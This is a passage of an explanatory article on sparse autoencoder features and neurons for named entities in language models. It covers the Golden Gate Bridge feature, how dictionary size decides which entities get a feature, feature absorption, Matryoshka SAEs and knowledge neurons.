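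The researchers called a feature dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which still had roughly 12 million alive features. Some of the dead features could still be for obscure people. If someone is mentioned once in 50 million tokens, a sample of 10 million has about an 82% chance of containing no mention of them.

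### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 of the bridge feature's activations on a scale from 0 to 3. A text scores 0 if it has nothing to do with the bridge, 1 if the connection is vague or lies elsewhere in the passage, 2 if the connection is loose or lies nearby, and 3 if the words that activate the feature are clearly about the bridge.

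Strong activations consistently scored high, and nearly all of the strongest were on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers chose this feature, and three others they scored the same way, because each was easy to interpret, so the scores don't show how a typical feature would score.

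The researchers made only a basic check of sensitivity. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek, Vietnamese and Korean, and deleted any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language, so it doesn't depend on the English spelling. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence normally gives the name in translation, and the English examples the researchers print all contain the name too. A harder test would be a description that doesn't name the bridge, such as "the red suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay".

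Pictures come closer to such a test, because a photograph need not contain a name. The feature fires on images of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text. Some features fire on almost any image, so the researchers removed those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature ranked first, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, so the result shows that the feature can respond to images but not how reliably it does. Still, it responds to both the picture and the written name. Only 27% of the selective units in the picture-story study of human patients responded to both.

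The feature is not the only one at work when the bridge comes up. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features are, in order:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages
5. names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

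Only the top feature stands for this bridge, but the other four together nearly identify it. A model without the bridge feature might therefore still have enough information to identify which bridge a text is about.

Dictionaries can also contain near-duplicate features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes "echo" features, which fire on similar inputs, in a dictionary for Llama-3-8B. The usual sparsity penalty does not prevent them, because two features at strength ½ incur the same penalty as one at strength 1. An echo can therefore result from the SAE's training and need not mean that the model represents the concept twice.

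### Most activations are weak

Critics used the researchers' own rubric scores to argue that the bridge feature's label describes its most extreme behaviour and ignores its usual behaviour. Strong activations are a small minority, and on the median token where the feature fires, the rubric rates the text as irrelevant to the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones mean little. They also observed that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. The reconstruction changes little because leaving out an activation adds roughly its square to the error, so dropping one activation of strength 10 adds about as much error as dropping 400 of strength 0.5.

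This is a good answer for detecting mentions of the bridge, because a threshold solves the problem. It explains less convincingly what the feature does in the model. A small reconstruction error can still matter for the output, and several weakly active features might together represent something that none represents alone, such as a landmark without its own feature.

The cause of the weak activity is also unclear. The researchers suggest that:

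- strength may reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is present
- the concept may have central and marginal examples
- the SAE may separate concepts imperfectly
- overlapping directions may interfere with each other
- the label may be slightly wrong

The weak activations often concern related places, but this does not rule out interference. Interference between random directions would bring in random topics, but the directions of related places are not random.

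### The bridge's neighbours

The researchers compared the directions of features by cosine similarity and found that features similar to the one for the bridge mostly concern places near it. Those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are among the most similar. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are less similar, and those for tourist destinations such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland are less similar still. Features for San Francisco itself are also similar to the bridge feature, and they become more numerous and more specific in larger dictionaries.

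This overlap in direction differs somewhat from the overlap in firing. Similar bridges make the feature fire weakly, but none of the neighbours the researchers name is another bridge. They name only a few, so other bridges may well be close too. They also rank the neighbours by closeness without giving the cosine similarities, so we can't calculate how far a push towards the bridge would also move the model towards Alcatraz.

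The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz have similar directions, which makes the bridge feature's label more credible. The SAE's training did not use the fact that Alcatraz is near the bridge, so the similarity must reflect something in the model's activations. But a model that had only learned which names appear in the same travel guides would probably show the same similarity.

### Do the features match neurons?

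An SAE would be of little use if its features only reproduced neurons, which researchers can inspect directly. To check for this, the researchers correlated the activations of a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with those of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, where 1 means the activations rise and fall exactly together. They also read the texts that activated some of the best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance to the features.

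A correlation of 0.3 is low but far above chance. Among 240,000 unrelated neurons with normally distributed activations, the highest correlation with a feature over 100,000 tokens would typically be below 0.02. Many features therefore have at least one partly related neuron.

Neurons that respond to several concepts would produce such correlations. Suppose a neuron switches on whenever a feature does, and also on ten times as many other tokens. If both are rare and either on or off, their correlation is about √(1/11), or 0.30. The comparison therefore rules out a dedicated neuron for most features, but not a neuron that responds to the same concept and about a dozen others. The comparison covered features of every kind, and features for named entities may differ from the rest.

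### Features for individuals

The researchers present features for individuals including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These six features come from the dictionary with 4 million features. The researchers report that such features fire on descriptions of the person and on relevant historical context.

The published evidence for each feature is a handful of the 20 texts that activate it most. Some of these refer to the person without using the full name. One Thatcher text calls her "Baroness Thatcher", one Lincoln text calls him "Abe", and an excerpt for Earhart describes her disappearance in 1937 without naming her. But the excerpts are only about a hundred characters long, so her name may come just before the excerpt. The researchers report no rubric scores, translations or pictures for these people, and no test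 of whether similar people activate the same features.

The Franklin feature could be interpreted in several ways. The texts it responds to concern the X-ray image that led to the structure of DNA, the claim that Watson and Crick stole her research, and the Nobel Prize she did not receive. A feature for the discovery of DNA's structure could respond to the same texts, and so could one for women whose colleagues took credit for their work. Testing the feature on texts about her later work on viruses, and on texts about Watson and Crick that don't mention her, would help to distinguish these interpretations.

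Public dictionaries for other models contain features for individuals too. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists one for Donald Trump in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model than Claude 3 Sonnet. A Trump feature for Llama-3.1-8B, also on Neuronpedia, raises the scores of "Donald" and "Trump" most, followed by "Ivanka", "Melania", "Oval" and "Apprentice". This resembles the CLIP neuron that fired for Trump's associates, but it is weaker evidence of overlap because a text about Trump is more likely than most to mention Melania next, so even a feature for Trump alone should raise the score of her name.

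A feature can also be selective for a name without representing a person. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each of 16 first names, an SAE with 1,024 features had at least one feature that responded mainly when that name was the right answer. Its average activation was between 30 and 52 in that case, and between 0 and 7 when the name belonged to the giver. The name appears in the sentence in both cases, so the feature doesn't simply detect it. The paper measured activations at the last token, just before the answer, so the feature probably reflects the name that the model is about to output.

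### Apple the company and "apple" the word

Researchers could use existing releases to survey entities in other models, but that work still has to be done. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of interpretability tools that includes SAEs. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

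For each feature, Neuronpedia shows labels written by a language model, how often the feature fires, and which tokens it promotes. The site computes the promoted tokens by applying the model's final scoring step directly to the feature's direction, skipping the layers in between. For features in early layers, the list is therefore a better guide to which words the direction resembles than to how the feature affects the output.

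Such labels can be wrong when a name is ambiguous. Neuronpedia labels one feature in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B as references to Apple and its products. Its ten most promoted tokens are all versions of "apple" or "apples", with various capitals and spaces. A feature for the company would be unlikely to promote "apples", so this is probably a feature for the word. Such a mistake is easy to make, because if most texts that contain "Apple" are about the company, then so are most texts that activate a feature for the word. A feature in layer 13 has much the same label and, according to Neuronpedia, also promotes the plural.

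An Amazon feature in layer 16 of Gemma 2 seems to represent something more like the company. On Neuronpedia, its promoted tokens include "Bezos", which is spelled nothing like "Amazon". They also include the Chinese name for Amazon, but "Bezos" is better evidence because Chinese uses the same name for the river.

"Washington" can be a city, a state, a president or the US government. Four features with that label behave quite differently:

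| Label | Model and layer | Share of tokens that fire it | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, a location | GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.023% | Washington, Seattle, Ottawa, Arlington, Spokane |
| The state of Washington | GPT-2, layer 4 | 0.113% | "ipeg", "flix", "circles" |
| Washington, D.C. | GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.025% | Punctuation that starts with a full stop |
| Places and events in Washington, D.C. | Gemma 2, layer 22 | 0.244% | Washington, DC, Potomac |

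Among the Neuronpedia features for "Washington", the layer 0 feature seems to combine several meanings of the word, since Seattle and Spokane are in the state, Arlington is across the river from the capital, and Ottawa is another country's capital. The state feature promotes nothing recognisable, so its output does not support its label. The D.C. feature promotes punctuation, which makes sense if it fires on the "C" of "D.C.", where a full stop comes next. In that case its main effect is to complete an abbreviation. Only the Gemma feature promotes something particular to the city besides the city's name, namely the river Potomac.

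How often a feature fires can show that its label is wrong. A feature for the name "Jordan" in layer 3 of Gemma 2 fires on 0.057% of tokens. Neuronpedia shows it promoting "Jordan", "JORDAN" and "Jordanian", so it doesn't separate the country from people called Jordan. A layer 7 feature has nearly the same label on Neuronpedia but fires on 1.659% of tokens. If the layer 3 feature fires on most mentions of the name, no more than about 3% of the layer 7 feature's activity can be on the name. Neuronpedia also describes one feature as covering both Washington, D.C. and the state, but that feature fires on about 2.6% of tokens and makes the word "Washington" less likely to come next.

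Labels can also get the kind of entity wrong. Neuronpedia labels a feature in GPT-2 Small as "names related to specific individuals". The tokens it promotes include Shannon, Ramsey, Williamson, Fulton, Polk, Cobb and Kern. These are surnames, but all are also names of US counties, which seems the more likely link. Neuronpedia gives another feature of the same model two labels, written by different language models. According to one, the feature fires for locations or organisations in political news, and according to the other, it fires for the word "Washington".

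Goodfire used a stricter check on labels. They gave a language model a feature's label and four texts, one that activates the feature and three that activate features with similar labels, and asked it to pick the text that activates the labelled feature. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. This is a sensible test for named entities because a label such as "technology companies" would not be enough to tell a feature for Apple from one for Microsoft.

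Features for entities may be easier to find in later layers. At layer 1, few attention blocks have brought in information from other words, so the activations for "Apple" depend mostly on the word itself. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features separate the meanings of one word, and found that deeper layers and attention both help. But early layers already contain some of the information needed to tell entities apart. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) used early-layer representations to distinguish entities that share a name, with about 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy tended to be higher for entities whose representations were better separated.

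These models read from left to right, so when a text opens with "Washington", no earlier words indicate whether the name refers to the president, the state or the city. Even a perfect feature for the city could not always identify it at that point. A test that looks only at the name's own token would count this as a failure, although the feature may fire correctly a few words later.

### Organisations

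There is much less evidence on organisations than on places, and somewhat less than on people. It consists mostly of single features that researchers came across while studying something else. They have not tested any of these in as many ways as the bridge feature.

The best example of a feature responding to an organisation that the text only implies is the Los Angeles Lakers feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The Lakers feature was active, although 69 other features were more active. A feature for the word "Lakers" would not have responded, because the sentence doesn't contain it. Turning off the Lakers feature had one of the five largest effects on the model's preference for the correct answer, Sacramento, over Albany. When the sentence asked for the team's biggest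 rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features mattered most for the answer "Boston". The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

Neuronpedia lists a feature in Gemma 2B for another sports team, the Jacksonville Jaguars, but only a machine-written label supports it. Other features cover organisations in general. One in GPT-2 Small has the label "references to organizational or company entities" on Neuronpedia. Another, for names of organisations or people, promotes "spokeswoman" and "spokesman", according to Neuronpedia. It would fire for thousands of companies without distinguishing between them.

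Political parties have had more attention, but the features mostly concern what people say for or against them. The Claude survey lists features for support of Trump's MAGA movement, criticism of Democrats and criticism of Republicans. Two related studies trained SAEs on a model's activations for tweets from the US Congress. The SAE in *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used 190,491 tweets and had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), the features resembled recognisable talking points, and one fired on combative rhetoric from both parties, with its top 30 examples split 16 to 14 between them. Sixty-four active features captured most, but not all, of the difference between the parties, so the model's representation of partisanship seems to be spread over many topics. Politicians' tweets are a poor place to look for a feature for the Democratic Party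 as an organisation, so these results don't rule one out. Neutral sentences about the party's founding or headquarters would be a better test.

The clearest result for a party outside the United States has the same problem. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared pairs of models using a crosscoder, a dictionary that two models share. They reserved some features for each model, which makes it easier to find concepts that only one has. In Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and several narrower ones for pro-China narratives. With an ordinary crosscoder, they found only one broad version of the party feature. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. All of these features concern a point of view, and a model can express the party's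 view of Taiwan without mentioning the party.

The closest thing to a feature for an AI developer is the ChatGPT identity feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken report in the same study. It is in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and fires most strongly on references to OpenAI. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the limitations of ChatGPT and other language models, but that is a topic rather than a company.

Organisations would be harder to test even with more data, because their boundaries are less clear than those of a bridge or a person. For example, the three labels for the Amazon feature in Gemma 2 differ in scope. One covers Amazon and its services and products, another covers the words "Amazon" or "AWS" (the company's cloud business), and the third covers only AWS services and their documentation. If the feature fires on "AWS", one researcher could count that as invariance, because AWS is part of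 Amazon, and another could count it as overlap with a different entity. The ChatGPT feature raises the same question about a product and its maker. Researchers have to settle which parts, products and people belong to the organisation before they can score a feature for it.

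## How dictionary size decides which entities get a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, leaving roughly 13 of the 32 without one. Since the model has information about these places, the gap must come from the dictionary or from the test.

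### The completeness test

The researchers gave the model a phrase that names a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each of the five strongest features responds to. A person then judged whether any description gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature fires for. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely would.

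One word in a machine-written description can therefore decide a borderline case. The test also misses a specific feature that ranks sixth, and it may count a feature for the word "Camden" as a feature for the borough, although Camden is also a city in New Jersey. The 60% is therefore a rough figure. The comparison between dictionaries is more reliable, since the same errors affect all of them, and coverage increased with size.

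### The frequency rule

To find out which concepts get a feature, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They chose one-word names with few other common meanings. They then counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

Concepts with frequent names nearly always had a feature, and those with very rare names did not. In between, the chance of having a feature rose gradually along an S-shaped curve, passing 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. This held for all three dictionaries, and the threshold was similar in all four categories.

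The largest dictionary has about 12 million alive features, so its threshold is slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Someone whose name appears once in 5 million tokens probably has a feature, while someone whose name appears once in 100 million tokens probably doesn't.

| Dictionary | Alive features | Name appears once in 5 million tokens | Name appears once in 100 million tokens |
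|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | Probably no feature | Probably no feature |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | Probably no feature | Probably no feature |
| 34 million | about 12 million | Probably a feature | Probably no feature |

The first person gets a feature only in the largest dictionary, although nothing in the model has changed.

Applying the rule to people is an extrapolation, because cities were the only named entities in the test. People and organisations are also harder to count. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, so a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb. A search for "Apple" or "Lincoln" would have the same problem, while a search for "Margaret Thatcher" would miss mentions of "Baroness Thatcher". Such errors matter little for someone far above the threshold but could easily change the prediction for someone near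 it.

It is also unclear whether the SAEs' training data or Claude's matters, because the two were so similar that a name rare in one is rare in the other. The SAE may have seen too few examples to learn a feature, or the model may never have formed a clear direction for the concept. The borough example supports the first explanation, though a model could know a borough without representing it as one direction in the middle layer. If the first explanation is right, training an SAE on text with more mentions of rare entities should help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a particular domain.

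Covering rare entities with a general dictionary would take far more compute. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features, 83 times as many as their largest dictionary has. If an SAE must be trained on each concept a fixed number of times, the training text has to grow by the same factor. Compute depends on the product of the two, so it would be about 7,000 times as high.

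### Entities without their own feature

General features can together specify an entity that has no feature of its own, as the other four features that fired on "Bridge" nearly did for the Golden Gate Bridge. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City, provided that "large" excludes Buffalo. A borough could likewise be represented as the sum of features for London, local councils and the county of Kent. Whatever the sum leaves out becomes part of the reconstruction error.

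A small dictionary can also merge an entity with other concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features mixes concepts that tend to occur together. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise, but the franchise had its own feature in a dictionary of 131,072.

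When someone searches a dictionary for a company and finds no feature for it, the search alone doesn't show whether the company is represented by a combination of features, covered by a broader feature, or left in the reconstruction error.

### From one San Francisco feature to eleven

Larger dictionaries also divide the features that smaller ones have, which is called feature splitting. The smallest Claude dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. The middle one has two more specific features instead, and the largest has eleven. But some features in larger dictionaries are new. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, with no counterpart in the smallest.

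Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to test whether a feature from a larger dictionary captures information that a smaller one lacks. They add the feature to the smaller dictionary and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the information was missing. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

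They applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. A feature was usually new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the 1,536 met this criterion, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The other 879 mostly represented information that the 768 already covered.

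Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one, so they were combinations of those features rather than parts of them. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Three features for colours and three for shapes can describe any of nine coloured shapes, with two features active each time. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to be active. The second dictionary contains no new information, but its sparsity penalty is lower.

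This matters for named entities because a person or place is also a combination of properties. A feature for a physicist might exist because the model represents that physicist as a single concept, or because the SAE's sparsity penalty is lower when one feature combines "physicist", "American" and "famous" than when three separate features are active.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than complete splitting, in which the general feature disappears. In absorption, the general feature remains and seems to work, but it fails to fire on some cases because more specific features fire instead.

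Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which letter various words begin with. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for each letter, then looked for the SAE features that matched each direction.

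One feature in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main S feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activations.

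To check whether the model used this, the researchers silenced the "short" feature, which reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than silencing any other feature did. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, silencing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So for this word, the "short" feature contained the information about the first letter.

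The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions, s and h, each of length 1. On the word "short", the activations are s + h. An SAE can reconstruct them in two ways:

- **Two features fire**, one with direction s and one with direction h. Each adds its strength times its length to the penalty, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2.
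- **One feature fires**, with direction s + h. Its length is √2, so the total is about 1.41.

Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, and they have the same loss on other words that start with S. Training therefore favours the second, in which the S feature does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept occurs only together with another, and they observed it in a tiny example built that way. It disappeared when they made the concepts independent. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

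Features for names can also absorb more general features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a small model whose training data was children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. The larger SAE, with 1,000 features, had a separate feature for each name, but its feature for female words was no longer reliable because it didn't fire on "Lily".

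The same could happen to a city and its landmarks. If texts about the Golden Gate Bridge are always also about San Francisco, the bridge feature can absorb the San Francisco direction, and the city's feature can then fail to activate on those texts. Anyone using the city's feature to find texts about San Francisco would miss them. Templeton and colleagues did not test for this, and most of the evidence on absorption concerns spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

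Absorption would also make landmark features more similar. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for the bridge, Alcatraz and San Francisco. If both landmark features absorb the city's direction, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that the bridge feature has Alcatraz and the Presidio as neighbours because the features share a component for the region, which a dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty would separate out. In their own SAEs, the median cosine similarity between features for two-letter word beginnings, such as "ab" and "ap", was 0.144 with 32,768 features and 0.008 with 131,072.

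If they are right, part of the overlap in direction between the bridge and the city comes from how the SAE groups concepts into features. Steering with the bridge feature would still push the model towards San Francisco, but this would not show that the model itself can't separate the two.

### Taking the Einstein feature apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such packages with a meta-SAE, a second autoencoder that breaks the feature directions of an ordinary SAE into more basic directions. They trained one on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and gave it 2,304 elements, about four of which were active for each direction.

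| Feature | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Android (operating system) | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, activities and actions |

The parts are mostly as expected, and they show that one direction can contain many kinds of information. Those of the Einstein feature include a spelling property, as absorption would produce. Even if the feature fires only on texts about Einstein, steering with it also adds its German, scientific and capital-E parts.

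To test whether the parts identify the feature, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to choose the right feature from five. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random features. The list of parts for Einstein would fit Max Planck about as well if it didn't include the capital E.

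The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% could contain what is unique to Einstein, so the decomposition doesn't show that the model represents him merely as a famous German scientist. It doesn't show that the model builds the direction from these parts either, since one can write any vector as a sum of others in many ways. However, the parts are unlikely to be arbitrary, because they closely resemble features in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

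Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two small models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those used for Claude.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general and specific features in one dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside each other. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations by themselves. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

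L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. (The full loss has an extra term that helps to prevent dead features.)

This removes much of the incentive for absorption. Suppose the feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes later. If the general feature doesn't fire on "Lily", the smallest reconstruction gets worse, because the later feature can't contribute to it. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had features for Lily and Sue, as well as one for female names that fired on both.

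The table compares Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs, a standard design that keeps a fixed average number of features active.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Variance in feature directions that a meta-SAE explains | 42% | 55% |

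The first three rows are for SAEs with 40 active features per token. The last row is from a separate pair with 36,864 features each, and the lower figure means the features share less information. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by about 90%, but they explain two percentage points less variance and take around 50% longer to train. Most of the researchers' quality measures also stayed level or improved as Matryoshka SAEs grew, whereas other designs often got worse.

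Researchers still have to choose the size of each inner dictionary, which affects which features have to be general. Absorption was worse with three nested dictionaries than with five. It was slightly better with ten, but the features were harder to interpret. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features at different sparsity levels or in different training runs. Nesting also doesn't obviously help with rarely mentioned people and companies, because the total number of features is the same and the smaller dictionaries favour features that are useful often.

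### What survives a change of size

Whether "the feature for X" is a fact about the model depends partly on whether it reappears in other dictionaries. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about this than Leask and colleagues. In their theory, activations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and a larger dictionary recovers more of them, starting with the most frequent. They prove that a dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers a feature if it is frequent enough compared with all the features too rare to fit, taken together. This threshold differs from the one in the Claude study, but it also favours frequent concepts.

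The experiments used dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. General features lost at one dictionary size could also return at a larger one. The feature for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" in the 512-feature dictionary, 24% in the 2,048-feature dictionary and 95% in the 131,072-feature dictionary. The largest dictionary also had features for music, jazz and John Coltrane, so a feature for a named person need not replace the features for broader categories.

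This seems to conflict with the finding that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries. One difference is that Peng and colleagues let more features be active in their larger dictionaries, up to 128 per text instead of 32. The dip disappeared when they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, which suggests that too much sparsity caused it. But Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size and sparsity isn't enough to solve absorption. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, so we don't know whether lost features would return in the residual stream of a model like Claude.

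Counting survivors also requires a definition of "the same feature". Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. They also show that when a feature splits into parts that keep its direction but never fire at the same time, the similarity in firing between the original and each part is the square root of that part's share of the original's squared activation. If the San Francisco feature had split this way into eleven equal parts, each would have a similarity to the original of 1 in direction but only 0.30 in firing. The original would then have eleven matches in the largest dictionary if matched by direction, but none if matched by firing with a threshold of 0.7.

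When an SAE has no feature for a named entity, this mainly reflects the dictionary rather than the model. Finding a feature is better evidence about the model, because the SAE has to learn the pattern from the activations. But dictionary size and sparsity also affect which texts activate the feature and what else its direction contains. The claim that "the model has a feature for X" would be strongest if the feature appeared in dictionaries of several sizes, with a similar direction and on the same texts.

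The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from the largest dictionary. In the smallest, a feature for popular tourist attractions responds to the bridge, but also to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Templeton and colleagues don't report whether the largest dictionary still has one feature each for Thatcher, Einstein and the other people with features in the middle dictionary, or whether the Einstein feature has split, as the San Francisco feature did, into something like separate features for the physicist, the celebrity and the name.

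## Silencing and activating single neurons

Whether an entity has its own feature depends partly on the dictionary a researcher trains. Neurons don't depend on a dictionary because they are part of the network itself, so anyone who silences neuron 10,941 in layer 2 of a given model silences the same thing. The question is what silencing a neuron shows about it.

### Knowledge neurons

An influential early experiment looked for neurons that express facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and gave BERT several differently worded sentences with the answer left blank. Each neuron then received a score for its contribution to the right answer:

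Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is w, and P′ is the rate at which that probability changes with w. The integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer falls when this one neuron is set to zero.

For each fact, the researchers kept about four neurons that scored highly on most of the sentences for that fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The score roughly measures the effect of silencing a neuron, so some fall was to be expected. The average of about four neurons per fact also comes largely from the method, since the researchers adjusted their cut-off until the average was between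 two and five.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar and found equally neat neurons, including one that contributed to "this" and "that" and another that contributed to "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't plural but tends to come before plural nouns. Silencing such neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For edits to facts, they cite success rates between 1.7% and 48%. They concluded that the neurons hold patterns of which words go together, not knowledge. So an intervention can have a measurable and fairly selective effect even if the neuron doesn't represent the thing researchers named it after.

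### Ranking neurons for 200 names

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay, Karasik and Geva looked for neurons that represent entities rather than facts. Dai and colleagues had reworded one fact many ways, whereas this study kept the name fixed and varied the attribute, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". A neuron that responds equally to both prompts may represent Trump.

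The researchers recorded the activation a of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Since some neurons are always more active than others, they rescaled it:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

This formula takes the mean and standard deviation over the prompts about one entity. (Both formulas have a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.) A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the name and by about the same amount each time. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate entity cell.

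They did this for 200 popular entities in seven models. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 28 layers and about 19,000 neurons per layer. For 99% of the names, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*.

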